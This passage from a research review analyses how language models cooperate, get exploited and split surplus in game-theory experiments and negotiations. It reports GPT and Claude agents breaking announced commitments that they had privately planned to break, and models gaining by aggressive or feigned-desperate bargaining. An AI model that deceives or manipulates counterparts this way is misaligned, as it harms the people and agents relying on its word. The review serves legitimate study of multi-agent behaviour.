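Expected payoffs account for where the six models switch to cooperating. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability m and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2m points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when m exceeds 50 percent. If the partner instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't match, defecting earns m + 3(1 − m), and the threshold rises to 75 percent. Both assumptions appear in the models' written reasoning, the first more often. In two variants of the game, each player received an extra 3 or 7 points whenever its partner cooperated, which lowers the 50 percent threshold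 to 20 and about 11 percent. In these variants, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma nearly always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 percent.

The models' reasoning also shows little care for their own kind, despite the paper's title. The researchers had another model search the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing its own payoff was important to every model, and concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the similarity score rose, and appeared in up to 96 percent of the reasoning. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, and it defected even at 100 percent similarity.

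These models differ too much in origin and training to show whether stronger ones respond more to similarity. However, the paper cites Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability correlated with attitudes more favorable to evidential decision theory. If those attitudes affect how models play, stronger models would cooperate more with their copies, and the gap between how they treat a copy and how they treat a weaker model could widen without favoritism.

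### How well do models judge who is similar?

A model that cooperates with similar partners needs to judge which partners are similar, and current models do this badly. In a further test, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told five of the models where the similarity score came from. The stated sources included tests of moral judgment, personality and expert knowledge, as well as two useless ones, die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about as much when the score came from dice or coins as when it came from a real test. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally discounted the random scores, but when such a score was 100 percent, they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively.

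The researchers then replaced the invented scores with real ones. They calculated some from how often two models gave the same answers on a test. For others, they showed a model its partner's answers and explanations, but not its own answers, and asked how similar the partner was. The two methods differed most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Agreement between the models' answers was low, and models given those scores before playing one another averaged 1.02 points each, barely more than they would get from mutual defection. Models given their own similarity ratings averaged 1.62.

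A difference in ability should be most visible on a hard test. The ratings depended more on the judge than on the model being judged, so a strong model might overlook a partner's weakness and cooperate with it as it would with a copy of itself.

Overrating similarity raises both players' payoffs only if both cooperate. At a reported similarity of 100 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro always cooperated and GPT-5.4 Mini always defected. If each made that choice against the other, DeepSeek would get 0 and GPT-5.4 Mini would get 3, whereas mutual defection would have given them 1 each. That would be a payoff transfer to GPT-5.4 Mini, caused by DeepSeek overrating their similarity.

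Models may also infer similarity from a partner's past moves when nobody gives them a similarity score. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of agents that are uncertain about how they themselves decide. If a partner has behaved as such an agent would have, the agent takes its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will cooperate too. The paper reports that agents built on foundation models, a class that includes language models, consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally.

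In repeated games, it is hard to tell whether a model is inferring that its partner is unlike itself or cooperating conditionally. A partner that often defects gives a cooperative model both evidence that they differ and a reason to retaliate. Either way, the model cooperates less with that partner than with a copy of itself.

### Do partners change each other's conduct?

An early experiment seemed to show strong models improving weak ones. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models negotiate issues such as a rental agreement. The models wrote private notes and public messages under word limits, and the researchers measured how often they kept to those limits. When paired with copies of themselves, GPT-4 always kept to the limits and Claude 2 almost never did. When different models were paired, those that had done well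 with their own copies kept to the limits less often, and the others did so more often. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the better models helped the weaker ones improve but performed worse as a result, and suggested that strong models could teach weak ones.

The published scores allow a more mundane interpretation. The last column below averages each model's self-pairing score with the mean self-pairing score of its four partners.

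| Model | Notes within the limit, self-pairing | Cross-pairing | Simple average of the model and its partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Chat-bison (Google) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Command (Cohere) | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Claude 2 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The simple average comes within 0.05 of every cross-pairing score, and it is equally close for the public messages. If the cross-pairing scores combine both players in each game, the models need not have influenced each other. If the scores describe each model separately, every model moved about halfway toward its partners, which would be unusually consistent.

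The difference in agreement rates is harder to explain away. On average, the five models reached agreement in 38 percent of games with their own copies and 46 percent with other models. Only Claude 2 agreed less often with other models (50 percent) than with its copy (61 percent). All five models are long obsolete, but the result is a useful exception to the pattern in Affonso's games, because models usually found it harder to reach a deal with a copy.

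### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have told a language model that its partner is weaker and measured whether it then cooperates less. Long and Teplica come closest, but their prompts identified the partner only by the model's own name or as another AI agent. The similarity experiments describe how a partner reasons, but a less capable partner can still reason in a similar way. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde lists among his group's ongoing questions whether cooperation can survive stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation.

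The experiment would be easy to run. A program would play the same moves in every game, while the prompt described the partner as a copy, a more capable model or a less capable one. Any difference in cooperation would then have to come from the description. Some prompts should also state that the partner will probably make the same choice as the model being tested. If that removed the difference in cooperation between a copy and a less capable partner, the difference would have come from the model's predictions of its partner's choice, not from the partner's weakness itself.

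In an experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, people cooperated less once they knew each other's intelligence, which gives some reason to expect models to treat a weaker partner differently from a copy of themselves. Models might react as people did, because they learned from human writing, or they might ignore a description of their partner's ability and wait for its first move.

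## What makes a model easy to exploit?

A partner can exploit a model without knowing how capable the model is, as long as the partner finds a move that the model responds to badly. Experiments have found four habits that partners can exploit: acting on non-binding announcements, cooperating after a betrayal, cooperating in a round that both players know is the last, and choosing predictably when they should randomize. Weaker models are more prone to some of these habits, but not all.

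### Trusting announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five agents played ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended moves in turn. After reading all the announcements, each agent chose its actual move, which didn't have to match the one it had announced. Comparing the plan with the announcement shows whether an agent that broke its word had already written that it would.

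The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Judged by price, Llama was the weakest, at $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $14 for GPT and $25 for Claude.

Llama's largest losses were in the diner's dilemma, where five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, while the expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays a fifth of the extra 6, for a net gain of 3.8, while each of the others pays 1.2 more. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each diner earns 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

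The table gives average payoffs per round for groups in which one agent differs from the rest. The last two columns compare these payoffs with those in groups of five copies of the same model, where Llama earned 2.99 and GPT and Claude each earned 2.00.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four | Lone agent's change | Change for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT, speaking first | 0.82 | 2.37 | −2.17 | +0.37 |
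| Llama among GPT, speaking last | 0.23 | 2.68 | −2.76 | +0.68 |
| Llama among Claude, speaking first | 0.02 | 2.62 | −2.97 | +0.62 |
| Llama among Claude, speaking last | −0.10 | 2.67 | −3.09 | +0.67 |
| GPT among Llama, speaking last | 6.31 | 1.82 | +4.31 | −1.17 |
| Claude among Llama, speaking last | 5.54 | 1.98 | +3.54 | −1.01 |

Every row shows a payoff transfer away from Llama. When GPT and Claude played together, each earned 2.00 because both always ordered the expensive dish. In the first round, they mostly said they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they truthfully said they would order the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although their payoffs had not improved.

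*When Agents Lie* attributes Llama's losses to its treating announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. The published figures support this explanation for GPT. Diners at the same table pay the same share, so two diners' payoffs differ by 5 in a round where they order differently and are equal otherwise. Llama's payoff among GPT agents, when it spoke first, implies that it ordered the cheap meal in 31 percent of rounds while they always ordered the expensive one. The GPT agents broke their word 79 percent of the time, and each time they had planned to do so privately beforehand. Llama's orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52 percent of the time, the most those rates allow. Apparently Llama ordered the cheap meal only when the GPT agents had promised to do the same.

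This explanation fits the Claude results poorly. By the same arithmetic, Llama ordered cheap in 52 percent of rounds, but the Claude agents announced cheap only 14 percent of the time. So in the rounds where Llama ordered cheap, at least 73 percent of Claude's announcements were honest warnings that it would order expensive. Llama agents also don't need a promise of cooperation from one another. In groups of five, they announced expensive and ordered cheap in nearly every round. Four Llama agents kept ordering cheap about 90 percent of the time even when a lone GPT agent ordered expensive in all ten rounds. Much of what looks like misplaced trust is probably a failure to retaliate.

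Speaking last widened Llama's gap in both kinds of group. The paper's explanation is that a trusting agent loses more when it has more announcements to trust. But every agent reads all the announcements before it orders, whenever it spoke, so this can't be the whole reason. The appendix also reports an odd result, with Llama ahead by 2.85 in groups of two Llama agents and three GPT agents. For that to happen, the GPT agents would have had to order cheap about nine times in ten, but they hardly ever did so in groups with four GPT agents. Either the mix changed GPT's behavior drastically or the table swaps the two models.

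The paper's main text reports only small gaps, below 0.40, in three of the other games, including the El Farol game, but its appendix contradicts this. In the El Farol game, each of five agents decides whether to go to a bar. Those who go earn 10 if fewer than half the group goes and lose 5 otherwise, and those who stay home earn nothing. A lone Claude agent speaking last among four Llama agents earned 8.55 to their 0.04, a gap of 8.51, the largest in the experiment. This isn't exploitation, because Llama agents stay home almost regardless of who else is playing and earn 0.01 among themselves, so Claude's presence did not reduce their earnings.

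A fishing game with a shared lake is closer to the diner's dilemma. Each agent can catch up to five fish, and nobody gets anything if the group's total exceeds 15. When one Llama agent spoke first in a group with four Claude agents, it earned 1.43 and they earned 2.10. In groups of their own kind, Llama agents earned 2.05 and Claude agents 1.15, so Llama did worse in the mixed group and Claude did better.

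### Failing to retaliate

How much a partner can gain by defecting depends on how the model responds. Let *a* be the model's rate of cooperation after the partner cooperates, and *b* its rate after the partner defects. At the conventional payoffs, a partner that always cooperates averages 3*a* points a round, one that always defects averages 1 + 4*b*, and one that alternates averages (1 + 4*a* + 3*b*)/2. If the model responds only to the partner's last move, no other pattern of moves can average more than the best of these three.

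The first two columns below give the rates that Affonso measured, in percent, and the last three apply the formulas to them.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partner always cooperates | Partner alternates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | **2.78** | 2.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | **2.51** | 2.18 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 2.02 | **2.12** | 1.73 |
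| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 1.52 | 1.86 | **1.91** |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 1.45 | 1.83 | **1.96** |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 0.43 | 1.12 | **1.89** |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.56 | **1.04** |

A selfish partner does best against Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash by always cooperating. It does slightly better against GPT-4o Mini by defecting every other round, and against the last four models by always defecting. A partner that always defects gains 4*b* points a round compared with mutual defection, while the model loses *b*. Ministral 14B would lose about a quarter of a point each round, and its partner would gain almost a full point.

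Llama 3.3 70B is the strangest case because its rates are reversed. A partner earns more than four times as much by defecting against it as by cooperating. Affonso calls this anti-reciprocal and points out that any counterpart could learn to profit from it. But Llama cooperates in only a fifth of rounds, so a partner can earn at most 1.89 points a round against it, well short of the 2.78 it can earn with Claude without exploiting it.

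The pattern may also come partly from Affonso's choice of games. His rates pool ten games, including a version of El Farol, where going to the bar is sensible when the others have been staying home. Pal and colleagues tested the same Llama model only in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it cooperated until its partner defected. Because Affonso pooled different games, the payoffs in the table are only a rough guide to how each model would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

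Failure to retaliate seems to become rarer with capability, measured by product tier. Affonso's nine frontier models cooperated after a partner's defection 3.6 percent of the time on average, and none exceeded 8.8 percent. The sixteen mostly cheaper models averaged 9.5 percent, and four of them exceeded 18 percent. The rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 18.3 to 5.6 to 2.8 percent over three generations. The two tiers faced different opponents, but this affects these rates less than overall cooperation rates, because they count only moves that followed a partner's defection.

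Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had each of five small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against four fixed strategies. Two were extortionate strategies of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, built to exploit the model, and two were generous strategies, built to reward it. The prompt gave the number of rounds and told the model to maximize its total score. A betrayal here is a round in which the model cooperated and the opponent defected. The last column compares the model's next move after a betrayal with its next move after mutual cooperation. Both measures are in percentage points.

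| Model | Type | Extra cooperation with generous opponents | Drop in cooperation after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, like the larger Llama model in Affonso's data. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models, which providers train to follow requests and which answer without long reasoning, tend toward "passive compliance", while reasoning models retaliate. The support for this is thin, because they compared only two models of one type with three of the other, and Olmo, a reasoning model, reacted even less than Gemma. Size can't explain the differences either, since all the models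 have between 7 and 12 billion parameters and the largest came third.

Retaliation also loses a model points against these opponents. Both extortioners open with a defection, and they cooperate only after a round in which the model cooperated. A model that defects after a betrayal may therefore earn 5 points in the next round, but the extortioner then keeps defecting at least until the model cooperates again. The harsher one, like Press and Dyson's example, leaves a constant cooperator with 1.91 points a round and a constant defector with 1. The reasoning models' results against extortioners clustered near mutual defection. Qwen's firmness stopped its opponent from getting far ahead, but probably lowered Qwen's own score too.

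Some of Qwen's defections were shortsighted. In its written reasoning, it often calculated the expected payoff for only the current round, where defection always wins, and ignored the effect on later rounds. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt reminding the models that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen then distinguished much better between the two kinds of opponent. The difference in its cooperation with them rose from 53 to 80 points, and it still retaliated almost as strongly. The reminder hardly changed Llama's behavior.

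A model that is slow to retaliate can itself take advantage of forgiving partners. In another test, Jung and colleagues had five copies of one model play ten-round games with each other, and told two of them to keep cooperating and to forgive after a brief punishment. Compared with games where no copy had this instruction, the other three copies cooperated 12 to 14 points more often in the Qwen and DeepSeek groups, but 9 to 12 points less often in the Llama and Gemma groups.

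Models may also defect more against a partner with a very good reputation. Jung and colleagues ran one-round games in which the prompt gave a stranger's record as a score from −5 to +5. The reasoning models generally cooperated more with strangers who had higher scores. But when told that their choice would stay private, they sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect +5 than against one with +4. The difference is small and could be noise.

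### Cooperating in a known last round

Retaliation protects a model only while another round remains. Affonso's models were told which round was last. The table shows cooperation rates in percent, again pooled over his cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
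| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 in round nine and not once in round ten. Its reasoning also shifted at that point from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". Claude still referred to fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning in the last round. Affonso takes this as a sign that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, though he acknowledges that it may not reason backward from the last round.

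Suppose that these two rates met in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro would always defect and Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate with probability 0.569, so on average

Gemini's payoff = 5 × 0.569 + 1 × 0.431 = 3.28

Claude's payoff = 0 × 0.569 + 1 × 0.431 = 0.43.

Compared with mutual cooperation, Gemini gains 0.28 points and Claude loses 2.57. The transfer is larger when each model's baseline is a game against its own copy. Two Gemini copies would both defect and earn 1 point each, while two Claude copies cooperating independently at their usual rate would average 2.38. Against these baselines, Gemini gains 2.28 points and Claude loses 1.95. Affonso tested both models only against fixed strategies, so he never ran Gemini against Claude.

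The true transfer might well be larger, because many of the fixed strategies had been defecting before the last round, which lowered Claude's cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated, and its overall cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds nine and ten. If Gemini had cooperated for nine rounds and then defected, and Claude had responded as usual, Gemini would have scored 4.71 in the last round and Claude 0.07.

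Even so, the damage is limited to a single round, since Claude would retaliate if its partner started defecting earlier. The risk is much greater in short dealings, and greatest in a single exchange between strangers, where the last round is the only one. A binding contract would remove the risk, since neither side could change its move at the end.

This habit isn't limited to weak models. The models that still cooperated in round ten were among the most capable that Affonso tested, judging by product tier, though Google's models in the same tier had stopped cooperating by then. Anthropic's newer Sonnet cooperated in the last round almost twice as often as the older one. GPT-5 Nano, one of the cheapest models, was safe from last-round defection only because it almost never cooperated in any round.

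### Choosing predictably

Some games reward a player for being unpredictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models in an uneven version of matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
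| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The prize *k* was 2, 4 or 8. Each player wants to guess the other's choice, and neither has a move that is better whatever the other does, so this isn't a social dilemma. In equilibrium both randomize, with each player's probabilities set by the other's payoffs. Row must play Top half the time, or Column could profit by always choosing the same side. Column must play Left with probability 1/*k*, which makes Top and Bottom equally good for Row.

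A predictable player loses this protection. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5. At *k* = 8, all six Row models chose Top between 95 and 99.7 percent of the time when they reasoned before answering. Row's large prize drew them to Top, as it did 96 percent of the people in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

Foster estimated what an informed opponent could gain. He used half of each model's answers to find the opponent's best reply and the other half to calculate what that reply would earn. He then repeated the test, giving each model a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 on request. The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

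| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 |

With the tool, the gains against Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain against Nemotron without the tool is large because, as Column, Nemotron mostly picked whichever option the prompt listed first. It therefore played Left about 47 percent of the time at *k* = 8, when the equilibrium rate is 12.5 percent. A Row player who always chose Top would average about 4.3 against it instead of 1.9.

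The models that remained exploitable were exploitable partly because they often didn't use the tool. Gemma used it in 98 percent of decisions when the prize was 2, but in only 7 percent when the prize was 4 or 8. In all sixteen of the replies that Foster read in full from games without the tool, Gemma computed the equilibrium correctly but still argued for one option. In one reply, it said it should be flipping a coin and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

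Foster also removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use. Without the tool, when the prompt asked for an option 10 percent of the time, five of the six models never chose it, and Nemotron chose it 2 percent of the time. With the tool, all six chose it between 7.5 and 11.7 percent of the time. Showing models their own past choices did not adequately replace the tool. When asked for 50 percent, five models then switched options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so anyone who had seen the last choice could guess the next.

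This weakness matters in social dilemmas because some good strategies require randomness. A strategy that forgives one defection in ten at random recovers from mistakes without making defection profitable. A language model given those instructions but no random-number tool would probably never forgive. If it instead forgave every tenth defection, its partner could time its defections to take advantage. Ben-Porath's proof that a small automaton can hold out against a much larger one also assumes that the small one randomizes perfectly, which none of these models can do unaided.

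A model's predictability can harm the owners of many agents at once. Two copies of a model usually make the same choice when they reason about the same prompt without the tool. As Row, copies of the same model agreed in at least 83 percent of cases for every combination of model and prize except Gemini's at *k* = 4. An opponent can therefore study one customer's agent and use what it learns against another's if the prompts are similar. Foster did not test whether a language model would notice and exploit such a pattern.

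There is little evidence that stronger models are less predictable. Foster doesn't rank the six models on a common scale, but without the tool, an opponent gained about as much from the commercial Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna as from the open Gemma and Qwen, which have about 30 billion parameters. None of the six was its provider's flagship, so a top model might do better. An owner who knows the right probabilities can largely fix the problem by putting them in the prompt and supplying the tool.

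## Does the stronger model capture more of the surplus in bargaining?

When one model is clearly more capable than the other, it usually takes the larger share of the gains from agreement. But flagship models from different companies can divide the gains just as unevenly, so a lopsided split is weak evidence of a capability gap. Stronger negotiators also tend to find better deals, which can leave a weaker partner with a smaller share of a larger total.

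In bargaining, a player can't simply take points from its partner, as it can by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides must accept the terms. Suppose a seller values an item at 40 and a buyer values it at 60. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than no sale and divides a total gain of 20, called the surplus. At a price of 58, the seller gets 18 and the buyer gets 2. Most people would call this unfair, but the buyer still gains by accepting. If the two fail to agree, they lose the whole surplus. When a deal has several terms, they can also lose part of it by agreeing on terms that don't maximize their total gain.

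### What would a fair split be?

Mutual cooperation is an obvious baseline in the prisoner's dilemma, but bargaining games have no equivalent. Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Of all the possible agreements, it picks the one with the highest product of the two sides' gains:

(A's payoff − A's payoff with no deal) × (B's payoff − B's payoff with no deal).

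For the item above, the product is (price − 40) × (60 − price). It is highest at a price of 50, where each side gains 10.

The solution is more useful when the two sides value things differently. Suppose two models must divide a book, a hat and a ball. The stronger model values them at 6, 3 and 1, and the weaker model values them at 3, 3 and 4. Both get nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows three of the eight possible divisions.

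| Stronger model takes | Weaker model takes | Stronger's payoff | Weaker's payoff | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Hat and ball | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 |
| Book and hat | Ball | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 |
| Hat and ball | Book | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

The top row has the highest product of all eight, so it is the Nash solution. Two poor negotiators might settle for the bottom row, which is worth only 7 points to them together. If the stronger model then persuades its partner to accept the middle row, the stronger model gains 5 points and its partner gains 1. But the stronger model still gets 3 points more than it would under the Nash solution, and its partner gets 3 points less.

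The solution also depends on what each side would get without a deal. If the stronger model could get 5 points elsewhere, the product would be 1 × 7 for the top row and 4 × 4 for the middle row, so the middle row would become the fair one. Under this kind of baseline, a good alternative is a legitimate source of bargaining power, and only what a player takes beyond the share that alternative justifies counts as exploitation.

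*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses such baselines for an exploitation index, which compares what models get with their fair shares in three games. In two of the games, dividing items and negotiating diplomatic accords, the fair share is the Nash solution. In the third, participatory budgeting, the players decide which shared projects to fund, and the fair share is based on Lindahl cost sharing, which charges each player according to how much it values a project. In a simple case, if a project costs 90 and is worth 100 to one player and 50 to the other, they pay 60 and 30.

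### Thirty models in three games

The thesis is evidently part of a larger project. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kinds of games and the same measure of capability, a model's rating on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). It covers more than 5,000 games, with over 30 models and up to ten players per game.

More capable models lost less of the available surplus and took more from weaker partners. The change from fair to exploitative play already happens within the range of current frontier models. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, by contrast, ratings on the same leaderboard hardly predicted whether models helped each other when they lost nothing by helping.

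The weaker side's payoff is its share multiplied by the total, so a smaller share lowers it and a larger total raises it. If the share falls from a half to two fifths, the total must grow by a quarter to keep the payoff the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

It is less clear which games protect the weaker side. In the paper, treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when the models differed in capability. In the Princeton thesis, however, the signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and diplomatic accords. In participatory budgeting, the players mainly struggled to coordinate when money was short. The project may have changed the treaty game or added models between the two versions. Another version of *Scaling Laws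 for Strategic Interactions* adds that greater capability did not always bring better results when the players' interests conflicted sharply.

Giving a model more reasoning tokens did not reliably improve its bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly found that GPT-5.2 reached agreement faster at higher reasoning effort but split the surplus with a copy of itself the same way. The advantage of highly rated models therefore probably comes more from their training than from how long they think during the negotiation.

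Weaker models often fail to reach much of the available surplus. *PieArena* had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with several terms and measured the share of the maximum surplus they reached. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96 percent, pairs of business students 87 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75 percent. The researchers then gave every model software that tracked the partner's preferences and planned each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 86 percent, while GPT-5 rose only to 97. In games between different models over several terms, the same software moved ERNIE 4.5 from twelfth to seventh among thirteen models. Some of a weak model's disadvantage is therefore poor organization, which its developers can correct with external software.

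Creating surplus and claiming it are also partly separate skills. Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students when it negotiated the job offer with a copy of itself, but *PieArena* places it among the leading models when different models negotiate several terms against each other.

### Ultimatums and exchanges

The most lopsided result comes from a game that gives one side very little power. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, used a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer and responder can bargain for several turns, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as proposer, averaged 83.35 (probably out of 100) against GPT-4.1 Mini. That would leave GPT-4.1 Mini with less than 17, whereas the Nash solution would give each side 50.

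Some of that gap comes from the role, since proposers generally had an advantage. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also earned noticeably more as proposer than the other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did, so the role can't explain all of it.

Ríos and colleagues took their games from *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which found GPT-4 to be the best negotiator of its time. The paper also found that a model could win much more often by acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate.

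In Ríos and colleagues' resource exchange game, each player starts with a stock of different items and proposes trades. Gemini 2.5 Pro again came out ahead when it moved first. Each player's score was how many more items it held at the end than at the start. Trades only move items between the players, so by this score one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the game has no surplus. However, the prompt told the models only to maximize their total resources, and some may have interpreted this as building a varied stock. A model that gave up three of one item for two of another would then lose by the score, even though the trade fit its interpretation of the prompt.

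The buyer-seller game is a better test because a sale creates a known surplus. The seller valued the item at 40 and the buyer at 60, and each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents both as buyer and as seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 Mini did badly in both roles, and GPT-4.1 bargained much better. The two have similar scores on general benchmarks, so those scores can be a poor guide to bargaining ability.

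When Ríos and colleagues had copies of the same model bargain with each other, the seller did better when the surplus was small and the buyer did better when it was large. The advantage shifted from seller to buyer at a surplus of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher who tested only one surplus and one assignment of roles could easily mistake this role advantage for a difference between models.

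### GPT-5.2 against GPT-5 Mini

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the clearest figures for a single unequal pair. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They take turns making offers on the quantity and total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. If it will average 40, the best order is 40 units, of which the buyer can expect to sell about 36, for about $2,161. Those 40 units cost the seller $1,200 to make, so the surplus is about $961, and any payment between $1,200 and $2,161 benefits both sides.

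The experiment covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models, but only 480 paired models from different product tiers, all between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini. The table compares these 480 negotiations with those in which each model was paired with itself.

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | $926 | $607 |
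| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Mini | 35.2% | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | 41.9% | $777 | $655 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | $680 | $824 |

Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the stronger buyer got 37.9 percent and the weaker one 35.2 percent, a difference of less than 3 points. Against a GPT-5 Mini seller, the difference was over 10 points.

Averaged over the buyer and seller roles, GPT-5.2 earned $878 per negotiation against GPT-5 Mini and $767 against its own copy, a gain of $111. GPT-5 Mini earned $621 against GPT-5.2 and $716 against its own copy, a loss of $95. The mismatch therefore transferred payoff from GPT-5 Mini to the stronger GPT-5.2. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's gain came when it was the buyer, whereas GPT-5 Mini lost about the same amount in either role.

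The stronger model also increased the total profit, but not by enough to compensate its partner. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini made $1,432 together, and the mixed pair made $1,499, but GPT-5 Mini's share fell from 50 percent to 41. At that share, the pair would have needed to make about $1,728 for GPT-5 Mini to earn as much as it did with a copy of itself, and the game's parameters allow an average of only about $1,561. GPT-5 Mini therefore had little to gain from a better partner. By contrast, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to capture a quarter of the surplus in the *PieArena* job negotiation, so a weak model there could give up some of its share and still come out ahead.

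### When both sides are flagships

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with one another. Each is its provider's flagship, so the three are equals by product tier. The table shows each model's profit averaged over both roles, and the last two columns show that profit minus what the model earned against its own copy.

| Pairing | First model's profit | Second model's profit | First model's change | Second model's change |
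|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini | $878 | $621 | +$111 | −$95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | $844 | $701 | +$66 | −$66 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | $794 | $693 | +$27 | −$75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | $873 | $636 | +$94 | −$132 |

Every pairing shows a payoff transfer, and Qwen3-Max lost more to Gemini 3 Pro than GPT-5 Mini lost to GPT-5.2.

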